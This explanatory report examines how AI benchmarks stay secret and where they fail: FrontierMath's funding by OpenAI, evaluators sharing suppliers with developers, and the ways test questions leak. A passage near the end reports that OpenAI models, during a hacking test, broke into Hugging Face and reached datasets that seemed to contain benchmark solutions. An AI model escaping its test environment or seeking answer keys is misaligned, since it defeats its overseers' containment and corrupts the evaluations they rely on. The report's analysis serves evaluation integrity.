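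Google's Big Sleep project is an example with known dates, although its researchers were looking for flaws rather than running a test for an outside evaluator. In early October 2024, their AI agent found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a small database program built into a vast number of phones and web browsers. They reported it to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day. The faulty code hadn't reached an official release, so ordinary users were never at risk. Google published an account of the discovery on November 1.

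The flaw could serve as a secret test question for barely a day, because SQLite's code is public and anyone could see the repair as soon as its developers made it. After November 1, anyone could also read the explanation. An evaluator could still have used the flaw to test a model trained before October 2024, provided the model had no internet access. For any model trained later, the answer would already have been public.

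Google could have kept the flaw secret and used it to test its next few models, but the faulty code would then probably have reached users in an official release. A laboratory that agrees to an eight-week hold in CASP chooses to risk losing a race to publish, whereas the people put at risk by a hidden software flaw haven't agreed to anything. The evaluator also can't guarantee that the flaw will stay secret, because an attacker may find it too, perhaps with the help of the same model.

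A single flaw also adds little to a large set of challenges. Irregular accepts that a flaw it has found can't serve as an uncontaminated test after disclosure. It can still keep the old version of the software to test whether models can exploit a known flaw, as long as it reports those results separately.

As a compromise, an evaluator could test other models on a flaw after warning the software's maintainers but before publishing the details. Security researchers often leave about 90 days between the two, so the tests wouldn't delay the repair. But if a model succeeded, its developer's logs would contain instructions for attacking unrepaired software. The evaluator would first need either a firm promise that the developer keeps no logs of the tests or a way to run the model on the evaluator's own computers.

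## What does a developer get when it pays for a secret test?

In 2024 OpenAI paid the non-profit Epoch AI to produce hundreds of secret mathematics problems for a benchmark called FrontierMath. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and a computer program can check the answer. OpenAI owned the problems and tested its own models on them. The public did not learn who owned the problems until January 2025, about a month after OpenAI announced a record score on them.

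### From launch to apology

Epoch AI presented FrontierMath on November 7, 2024, as a set of new, unpublished problems, of which the best models could solve less than 2%. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. Epoch AI's job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and a base rate of $2,000 a month for full-time work.

The mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements, which covered only the confidentiality of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI also told contributors not to email the problems or work on them in common online tools, in case they leaked. Most contributors believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a contractor whose account The Decoder summarises. Many didn't know that OpenAI was paying, or that it would receive their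 problems and solutions. The paper that introduced FrontierMath didn't mention OpenAI.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its paper, with a new line thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". That version didn't yet explain who owned the problems or had the answers.

In January 2025 the contractor complained publicly, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, confirming that OpenAI had the dataset and had tested o3 on it in-house. Epoch AI had not yet verified the score.

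Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI was still finishing those 50 as a holdout set, and OpenAI would get only their statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.

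### What could Epoch AI have told the mathematicians?

Besiroglu's apology and the later statement describe the contract differently.

| Subject | Besiroglu's apology | Epoch AI's later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Naming OpenAI | The contract prevented this until around the o3 launch. | Epoch AI needed permission to do so publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission before the o3 announcement. |
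| Telling contributors that an AI company was paying | Epoch AI told some of them, without naming the company. | The contract allowed this, but many contributors didn't know. |
| Telling contributors that OpenAI had access to the problems | The contract prevented this. | The statement doesn't say whether the contract allowed this. |
| The holdout set | OpenAI had not seen it. | It was unfinished, and OpenAI would get the problems without the solutions. |

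The two accounts of the funding can both be true. The contract may have barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but let it say that some AI company was paying. In that case, the contract doesn't explain why many mathematicians didn't know that an AI company was paying.

The secrecy about access is more serious. If Besiroglu described the contract correctly, Epoch AI had agreed not to tell its contributors who would read their work. Had they known, some might have refused to help OpenAI, or asked for more money than they would charge a non-profit. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch AI should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

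### What OpenAI promised

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or on anything derived from or inspired by it, and had not used it to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". McAleese said OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and had looked at the scores only after choosing which version of o3 to announce.

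If this account is accurate, it answers the main suspicions about o3. It is specific and fits the short time between the writing of the problems and the announcement. But it depends on an employee's word and an unwritten agreement, and it doesn't cover later models. A written promise would have been just as hard for outsiders to check, though OpenAI would have risked more by breaking it.

Glazer thought that the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about internal results. The second claim seems too generous, since a record score helps a company attract customers and investors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful". Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Marcus wanted OpenAI to reveal whether it had trained on the material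 "directly or indirectly".

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had announced a score of 25.2% in December. The gap is weak evidence of cheating, because both the model version and the set of problems had changed, but it does mean that customers couldn't count on getting the performance OpenAI had advertised.

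### What access gives without training on the answers

A developer that has the problems can learn their style, what kinds of answer they require, which software tools help and where its model goes wrong. It can then write or buy similar problems for training. Epoch AI has published a few problems that anyone can study, but OpenAI has hundreds.

A holdout set can't reveal this advantage. Glazer explained that Epoch AI was picking the held-out problems at random from a larger batch of problems produced in the usual way, so a model that had learned the style would do better on them too. McAleese's denial covers this possibility for o3, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI has done it with later models.

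The developer can also use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, each of which solves a quarter of 300 problems on average. Chance would spread their scores with a standard deviation of:

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 300) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The best of the ten would typically score nearly four points above its true level. The real effect would probably be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems. But a developer could repeat the comparison at every stage of development, and a holdout set of 50 questions is far too small to detect a gain of this size.

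OpenAI had the means to do this, since it had tested o3 itself, but McAleese denied that it had done so with o1 or o3. For later models, Epoch AI says that OpenAI has access to FrontierMath "for evaluations", which could include evaluations of unfinished models.

There is much better evidence that access helped OpenAI time its announcements. It could score o3 privately and publish the result when it announced the model, before Epoch AI had checked the score and while many of the mathematicians still didn't know who had paid them. OpenAI also controlled when its own role became public. Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose that role before the test's November launch but got it only in time for the o3 announcement, though nothing shows why OpenAI took that long. OpenAI could also choose how much detail to give. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of a mathematics olympiad,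 a contest for school pupils, and OpenAI didn't reveal in the announcement how many of the problems o3 had solved were at that level.

Owning the problems now gives a developer less of a timing advantage, because Epoch AI tests some models before their release. A rival that gives Epoch AI early access can have a score ready for its own launch.

The contract gives OpenAI access that rivals lack, so this advantage is also well documented. OpenAI can compare each of its model's failures with the intended solution. A rival may receive the problem statements when Epoch AI tests a model on the rival's computers, but it doesn't get the solutions. Sharing the solutions with every developer would have been fairer but would have made leaks more likely. Both the unfairness and the added risk of leaks could have been avoided if no developer had received them.

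This advantage hasn't kept rivals from taking first place. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of 48 problems in FrontierMath's hardest part, or 48%, a record at the time. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on the same part, although OpenAI had access to most of the problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Google set no limit on how much computing its system could use.

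### Scores on the problems OpenAI doesn't have

The original FrontierMath problems, Tiers 1–3, range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare OpenAI's scores on the problems it has solutions to with its scores on the held-out problems.

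| Model | Part of the test | Problems with solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

On Tier 4, both models scored higher on the problems OpenAI had never received, the opposite of what a leak would produce. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and five of them were held out. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but Epoch AI found that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap was statistically significant.

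These results are good evidence against wholesale memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answer key would have scored far above 52% on the problems in it. The results can't rule out a modest benefit, because the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage on the others. Publishing the same breakdown for Google's and Anthropic's models would help show whether they are easier, since neither company has the solutions to either group.

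The answer key also had many errors at the time. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. On June 12 Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. All the scores in the table predate this version.

### How the terms changed

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It did so for Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded. Epoch AI held a two-day symposium in 2025 to finish the Tier 4 problems, and asked each participant to bring one based on their own research. Participants received a travel stipend. On the symposium's web page, Epoch AI names OpenAI as a funder and says that OpenAI has access to all but the held-out problems.

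The holdout terms are also stricter for Tier 4. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 unpublished problems in the original Tiers 1–3, including the 53 whose solutions Epoch AI keeps. For Tier 4, Epoch AI held back 20 of the 48 unpublished problems entirely.

Readers who look up the scores now usually learn about the arrangement. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access in its notes on the data. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the page for the corrected test, has the same disclosure and links to a conflict of interest statement. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

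Epoch AI chose different terms for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched as a pilot in early 2026 with a grant from the foundation Schmidt Sciences. The problems are public, and mathematicians have tried and failed to solve them, so there are no secret answers to sell. Epoch AI withholds the verifiers, programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Any company can buy access to them, and Epoch AI promises in *FrontierMath* to grant it on uniform terms and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must tell Epoch AI and the mathematician who proposed it, and all three have the right to publish the solution jointly, so the buyer can't keep the discovery to itself.

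Epoch AI alone owns this set, and it says only OpenAI has bought access so far. That access probably gives OpenAI a smaller advantage than it has in the older tiers. In August 2026 a researcher from Anthropic reported a solution to one of the problems, crediting three people and the company's Claude model. The task was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A computer can check such a grid in moments, so Anthropic's team didn't need the verifier.

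The newest set contains nothing secret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with all the testing code public. Nobody can gain an advantage by owning the problems, but the set will become less useful as a test as solutions are published and enter training data. A developer can still benefit from early testing. Epoch AI ran a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved two problems, while the four other models it tried solved none. Many further attempts with Astra brought its total to five solved problems. Those attempts raised the computing cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000, and Epoch AI rightly left them out of the official score.

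### The case for taking a developer's money

Good problems are expensive. At the advertised rates, 300 of them would cost between $90,000 and $300,000 in fees, not counting Epoch AI's own staff or the cost of reviewing the problems. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for a pilot. Without OpenAI, FrontierMath might have been much smaller or not existed at all.

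OpenAI also left Epoch AI free to publish results that OpenAI might not like, including the low score for the released o3 and Google's later record. Developers continued to use FrontierMath, and OpenAI cited a score of 40.3% on Tiers 1–3 when it promoted GPT-5.2. The economist Paul Romer was therefore too pessimistic when he described the benchmark's "collapse" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*.

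It's harder to judge whether Epoch AI had any real alternative, because it hasn't named the funders it approached or explained why they didn't pay. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $4.1 million general support grant from Coefficient Giving in April 2024. That grant could have covered the mathematicians' fees, but it would have left less money for Epoch AI's other research.

Even if OpenAI was the only willing funder, it could have funded FrontierMath without getting ownership, exclusive access or a say over when the public learned of the deal. Open Problems has none of those terms, and OpenAI still pays for access to it. Epoch AI may have had less room to bargain in 2024, when it was smaller and FrontierMath had no reputation.

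Epoch AI has more funding now, including a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but it still does business with the companies it tests. In 2026 OpenAI paid for the verifiers and for an audit of the FrontierMath data. Epoch AI also lists a contract with Google DeepMind for the evaluation of that company's AI co-mathematician. It gives amounts for most of its donations but not for these contracts, so outsiders can't work out how much it would lose if OpenAI stopped paying.

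## What happens when evaluators and developers share suppliers?

OpenAI got access to FrontierMath by paying for it. A developer can also buy training material from the people who wrote a secret test, without owning the test or seeing any of its questions. Some data companies both sell training material and run tests, developers' employees write test questions, and SecureBio has supplied training data to companies of the kind it assesses. There is no public proof that any of these overlaps has changed a score, but each gives someone a reason to act in a way that would.

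### Experts who work for both sides

Suppose a virologist writes an evaluator a test question about a cell culture that keeps dying. A month later, a developer offers to pay the virologist for questions with worked answers, which it will use as training examples in post-training. The cell culture problem may well be the best one the virologist has, so they might reuse it for the developer.

Evaluators and developers probably share suppliers often, but named examples are hard to find because developers rarely publish the names of people who write their training data, and evaluators often let question writers stay anonymous. It is easier to show that both sides recruit the same sort of people, sometimes through the same company. Scale AI, an American data company, sells developers the work of human annotators. Verdict reports that they include historians and scientists with advanced degrees,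 and that one annotation can cost up to $100. Scale also helped organise Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge whose question writers were mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees.

Scale's contributors also judge finished models. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a public ranking that relies on their votes. Scale doesn't pay them to vote, but they get free use of models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. This is the clearest sign of one pool of people doing both jobs, although they supply votes here, not secret questions.

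Two of Scale's largest competitors, Mercor and Surge AI, supply Meta with training data, according to TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*. Mercor also provided participants for Anthropic's trial on planning a biological attack, so it has worked on one developer's training and another's test, though not necessarily with the same people.

### Scale AI and Meta

By 2025, Scale's clients included almost all the leading AI companies, according to the Semafor article *Meta’s $15 billion investment in Scale AI comes with a hidden perk*. Scale had been ranking models from such companies since May 2024, using private questions that it wrote and paid for itself. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (Scale AI, 2024) calls the company a third-party evaluator and promises datasets that "can't be gamed".

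By default, Scale ranks a developer's model only the first time that developer has any model tested on a given set of questions, because the questions may remain in the developer's logs. It can make an exception for a major launch, but then it greys out the result and notes the risk. The rule doesn't cover the training data that Scale sells. A developer could buy mathematics problems from Scale and then enter Scale's mathematics ranking without ever having logged a question from that ranking.

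Scale AI's *Advancing Frontier Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a service that Scale also sells to developers for finding and fixing their models' weaknesses. People mark a model's poor answers and explain what is wrong with them. Software groups similar explanations into "error modes", such as ignoring an instruction about style, and the developer can then retrain the model on data aimed at those errors. Scale cites its work on Humanity's Last Exam and other tests as a reason to trust the service. Preparing models for Scale's own rankings would take much the same skills, though Scale doesn't offer to do this.

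In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, almost half of Scale's $29 billion valuation. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board, Fortune (2025) reported. Other developers worried that Meta could now learn their plans, since the data a company orders shows what it wants its next model to do. Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were considering it. *How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a rush of business to other data companies.

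OpenAI's departure is harder to interpret. Its finance chief first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Days later, Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that it was winding down that work. But according to Verdict, OpenAI had already reduced its reliance on Scale months before the Meta deal.

The departures are good evidence that developers care about a supplier's ties when their own secrets are at stake, but they aren't evidence that Meta saw a rival's data or any of Scale's test questions. Several sources told TechCrunch that researchers in Meta's new AI unit considered Scale's data low in quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. A developer that left Scale for either of those companies would still have shared a supplier with Meta.

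The deal also gave Scale a conflict of interest that its rule about logs was not designed to address, because Meta, whose models Scale might rank, was now a major shareholder. Scale still kept expanding its evaluation business. In a policy paper, the company argues that the US government relies too heavily on developers to assess their own systems and needs an independent source of evaluations. That argument is fair, but it also counts against relying on Scale to test Meta's models.

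### Developers' employees as question writers

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private holdout set. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised it with Scale. Their paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes how they attracted writers. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Writers first had to test their questions on several leading models, and they made more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers.

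*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists at least four contributors who worked at Microsoft, which develops models and is a major investor in OpenAI. Its listed affiliations also include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models the paper tests.

These ties can't have affected scores on the public questions much. Nearly 1,000 people contributed an average of about 2.5 questions each. If the four Microsoft employees wrote an average number, they supplied about ten questions, and a model that had learned all ten answers would gain at most 0.4 percentage points. Even if each wrote ten times the average, the gain would be no more than four points. Developers also don't need an employee to get the public questions, since anyone can read them.

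The holdout set is more sensitive, because an employee who wrote some of the hidden questions knows their answers. Readers can't tell how many such people there are. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) says its list of contributors is incomplete because many chose to stay anonymous. The organisers could count the contributors' ties to developers and publish a total, because they required a name and affiliation with every question.

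Affiliations also go out of date. The *Nature* paper lists Wang under Scale, which was correct when the journal received the paper in May 2025. By the time it appeared in January 2026, Wang had been at Meta for about seven months.

### SecureBio's work for developers

SecureBio's AI team both tests AI models and helps to make them. In their review of 2025, Mueller and Donoughe report that the team delivered training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics, which went directly into the design of several leading models. A developer can use such a list to remove documents on those topics before pre-training, so the model never learns from them. The team also licensed its tests to several developers, assessed unreleased models and checked the quality of other evaluations.

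SecureBio receives money from both private funders and governments. Mueller and Donoughe mention a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", by which they probably mean the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records an earlier grant of $37,000 to measure how well experts did on the virology test. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the European Commission, as part of a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI, after winning a similar contract from the US government. SecureBio therefore helps regulators to judge the same companies that license its tests.

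In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave $17.2 million to another part of SecureBio, its Detection team. The team looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs and wants to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three.

The principles SecureBio follows in its assessments draw partly on a standard called AEF-1. The table lists SecureBio's work and income alongside the rules that apply to them, including the rules in its announcement of the OpenAI Foundation grant.

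| Work or income | SecureBio's rule |
|---|---|
| Assessing a developer's model | It sometimes charges for its costs and promises to disclose whether it did. Payment never depends on the results. |
| Licensing tests | Developers may not train on any part of them. |
| Supplying training data and topic lists | The general promise to disclose "other potential conflicts of interest" applies. |
| Grants from an industry body | No developer may have organisational or financial control over its research. |
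| OpenAI Foundation grant | Only Detection may spend it. The AI team has separate leaders, budgets and projects. |

A separate conflict-of-interest policy supplements the principles. The principles are most specific about payment for an assessment, the most obvious conflict, and least specific about training data and topic lists, where the same team may be testing the effects of its own work.

SecureBio uses its BioTIER test both to advise developers and to score their models. The test has 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. SecureBio designed it to inform developers' decisions about what to leave out of training and what their models should refuse. Using the same test for both purposes is reasonable if everyone agrees on what is dangerous. But if SecureBio has misjudged what is dangerous, a developer that follows its advice will still get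 a good score.

### How a shared supplier could distort a score

Much of a question writer's work is thinking of the problem, and the writer can resell that problem with little extra effort by changing the virus, the symptoms and the numbers. A search for the test's canary string wouldn't find the new version, and an agreement to keep a question confidential may not cover the idea behind it. Some suppliers, including Scale and SecureBio, are well documented as having both evaluators and developers as customers, and Turing advertises the same cybersecurity tasks for training and testing. The claim that individual writers reuse ideas from secret tests is only an inference, though they have an obvious financial reason to do so and would run little risk of discovery.

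Suppliers also have reason not to offend their customers. OODA Loop's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* reports that Scale lost important clients and cut jobs in the months after the Meta deal. An evaluator can lose access as well as money, because a developer decides who gets to test its next model before release. Some developers can also delay a report. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the assessment. METR disclosed this at the top of the post and explained that OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

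Developers' power over evaluators is documented, but the claim that evaluators soften their findings as a result is an inference. SecureBio's reports on OpenAI's models provide some evidence against it. SecureBio found incomplete refusals in GPT-5.5, and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts in BioTIER, while the best models refuse more than 90%. These results are damaging to a company whose cooperation SecureBio needs, but they can't show whether it left anything out. A supplier of safety data could even have a reason to be too harsh, since every weakness it finds makes its other products more attractive.

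A developer can also buy practice material for a secret test without anyone breaking a promise:

1. It reads the public description of the test, which usually gives the subjects, the format and a few examples.
2. It asks a data company for several thousand questions of the same kind.
3. The company recruits specialists, some of whom may have written for the test, and they write new questions from their own knowledge.
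4. The developer trains its model on these questions, and its score on the test goes up.

Scale's offer of retraining on targeted data is evidence that such material is for sale. The claim that a developer has bought some to raise its score on a particular secret test is an inference, and the size of any effect on the score is unknown. Singh's leak experiment doesn't help estimate it, because it exposed models to the same facts it later tested.

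Part of the gain could be genuine. A model that has practised on thousands of virology problems is probably better at virology, and a good test should show that. But the score is misleading if the model has improved much more at answering this kind of question than at helping in a laboratory. A holdout set from the same writers can't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement, for the same reason it couldn't with FrontierMath.

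A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities, and a shared supplier could also help it get one. If a developer uses SecureBio's topic list to remove training documents, its model will do worse on SecureBio's questions about those topics. That is mostly good, because the model does know less about them. But if SecureBio has overlooked some hazard, it is likely to be missing from both the list and the test, and the model will look safer than it is. This risk is also inferred, because it isn't clear how closely the lists and tests match. A second evaluator with its own experts might reduce it, but better disclosure of SecureBio's income wouldn't.

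### Could anyone else write the tests?

A ban on overlap would work only if enough experts remained to write the tests, and in biology there may be too few. An evaluator that turned away everyone who had worked for a developer might find nobody able to write questions as specialised as those in World-Class Biology, or might find only people the developers hadn't wanted.

A ban could also make models more dangerous. Someone who knows which virology papers a model shouldn't learn from also knows what to test it on. If SecureBio had to choose between the two jobs, less knowledgeable people might do the other one.

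Research funders have a similar problem, because the person best able to judge a proposal is often a colleague or rival of the applicant. Funders usually don't ban such people outright. *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors, reviewers and panellists*, from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, says that having a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing, but assessors must recognise it, disclose it, and then either eliminate or manage it.

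Scarcity of experts is a much weaker excuse in broader fields. Humanity's Last Exam drew contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, and its organisers had about 6,000 candidate questions left after the first round of expert review, so they could probably have done without those from developers' employees. The excuse is weaker still for data companies, since Scale's customers quickly found other suppliers when they had a reason to look. A shortage of virologists may justify letting a virologist work for both evaluators and developers, but not letting one company keep the secret test and sell training data on the same subject.

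### Disclosure, exclusivity, recusal and separate teams

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It lets readers treat a result with caution, but they still won't know how many points to take off. It can also conflict with the anonymity that evaluators promise their writers. An evaluator could avoid this conflict by publishing totals, for instance that 12 of 68 writers had done paid work for a developer in the past two years, along with the number for each company.

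If the evaluator also recorded which questions those people wrote, it could check whether a company's model did unusually well on questions by the company's own suppliers. It would have to run other companies' models on the same questions to see whether those questions were just easier. The check might catch heavy coaching, but it would miss a small advantage. With 250 questions in each group and a score of around 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to nine percentage points, and the comparison with other models would add more noise.

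Under an exclusivity period, a writer would agree not to produce similar material for developers for a set time. The period would have to last as long as the test was in use, since a developer could otherwise buy the material as soon as the period ended. That could be expensive, because a specialist who sold ten annotations a week at Scale's top price of $100 would earn $52,000 a year, and few would give that up for a $500 prize. A promise not to reuse a question's central idea would cost less but would be almost impossible to enforce. Exclusivity seems more practical for companies, because they have contracts that an evaluator can ask to see.

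Recusal means a person with a conflict stays out of a particular decision. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue goals of their own, removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from its evaluation of that developer, according to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The British government combined recusal with selling investments. Ian Hogarth, the first chair of its AI Safety Institute, sold shares in Anthropic and three other AI companies at their June 2023 value, so as not to profit from anything that happened after taking the job. The government says Hogarth would also stay out of purchasing decisions involving the remaining investments.

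These methods suit managers and reviewers, but a question writer can't forget the answers. An evaluator could instead exclude questions written by Google DeepMind's employees when scoring Google's models. CASP could likewise exclude a laboratory's own proteins when scoring that laboratory's predictions. In a test as large as Humanity's Last Exam, this would probably remove very few questions.

Separate teams can help when the two kinds of work have little in common. SecureBio's Detection team doesn't write questions for AI models, and the SecureBio announcement says the OpenAI Foundation grant places no limits on what anyone there may publish. The remaining worry is that SecureBio as a whole would like another grant. Apollo's policy is stricter. It charges developers a market rate for evaluations and refuses grants and investments from organisations it tests. This would exclude money from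 a developer's charitable foundation only if Apollo counts the foundation and the developer as one organisation. Other evaluators may soon have to make the same decision, because OpenAI says its foundation also intends to support independent testing.

SecureBio's separation doesn't address the closer overlap, because Mueller and Donoughe describe the AI team as making both the tests and the training datasets. Having entirely different people do each job would be difficult when experts are scarce. A smaller step would be to keep the holdout questions from any staff who prepare training data. SecureBio already withholds those questions from every outside organisation, so extending the rule to some of its own staff should take little extra effort.

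## How does secret test material leak, and can anyone tell?

A data company can sell a developer practice questions without seeing the secret test. Sometimes the secret questions themselves leak through the developer's servers, a contributor, a break-in at a supplier or a copy on a public website. Evaluators can make each kind of leak less likely, but they can rarely prove afterwards whether one happened.

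### Questions on the developer's servers

When a test runs on a developer's servers, the usual safeguard is a zero-retention agreement, in which the developer promises to delete each question and answer once the model has replied. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, requires one from every company whose servers receive its unpublished puzzles. It still expects some leakage over time, so it calls those puzzles "semi-private".

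In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these terms for its most capable models. It keeps everything users send to those models, and every reply, for 30 days to support its safety work, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that ARC Prize then declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, the first public model under the rule.

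In September, Anthropic changed its policy and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from businesses. Anthropic had talked to more than 100 of them, and banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to use the models. These businesses probably influenced the decision more than ARC Prize's puzzle test did. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists scores for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not the retention terms for those tests.

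An evaluator with a zero-retention agreement can still leave copies behind. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the exceptions:

- Fable 5.2 and similar models still require 30-day retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises something else.
- The agreement doesn't cover Anthropic's web console, so an employee who tries out a question there has stepped outside it.
- Batch processing, a convenient way to send hundreds of questions at once, involves 29 days of storage.
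- If the model runs code on Anthropic's machines, as it might in a hacking test, Anthropic can keep the data for up to 30 days.
- If Anthropic's automatic safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years.

The last exception matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. If the filters behind those refusals also trigger the longer storage, the promise to delete is least likely to cover the most hazardous questions. An evaluator that works with Anthropic before a release may be able to negotiate better terms.

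A developer can store a question without training on it. Anthropic promises never to train on retained data without the customer's permission, and there is no particular reason to doubt this. But an employee could misuse any stored copy or an intruder could steal it, and the evaluator can't inspect the developer's computers to check that the copies have been deleted.

A model with web access can also leak a question to other companies. When it searches for part of a puzzle, the search engine receives that text, and the websites it visits may record the request. ARC Prize keeps web search off for this reason.

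### Break-ins

In spring 2026 Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data, confirmed a security breach. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The intruders got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. They allegedly took four terabytes of data, including database records, source code, internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Alger, 2026, *AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic*). Some of the data appeared on a leak site.

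The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The main commercial worry was that rivals could learn how these companies train their models. It isn't clear whether the stolen files included anyone's secret test questions. The breach is good evidence that a supplier to several developers can lose a lot of material at once, but it isn't evidence that any test score is wrong.

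An evaluator whose questions pass through such a company depends on that company's security and software as well as its own. Mercor's security incident began with a library that thousands of other companies may use. The simplest protection is for the supplier to delete its copies once it has delivered the questions. That wouldn't stop an intruder who was already inside, but it would limit what they could take to work in progress.

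The model taking a test can also look for the answers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets, in July 2026 during an internal OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that seemed connected to benchmark challenges and solutions, though Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company doesn't claim every file was a verified answer key. Evaluators who test capable models on hacking therefore need to store the answers where the model can't reach them even if it escapes the test environment.

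### Contributors, copies and canary strings

When a contributor to CASP publishes a structure too soon, the organisers can find it in a public archive and cancel the target. A question writer who sells a reworked question to a developer leaves no such record, so contracts are the main defence. For AILuminate, a set of tests for harmful behaviour, MLCommons requires its data providers to accept non-disclosure terms and rules on the origin of each prompt. It also withholds the prompts from most members of the working groups that define the hazards, so there are fewer people to question if a prompt turns up elsewhere.

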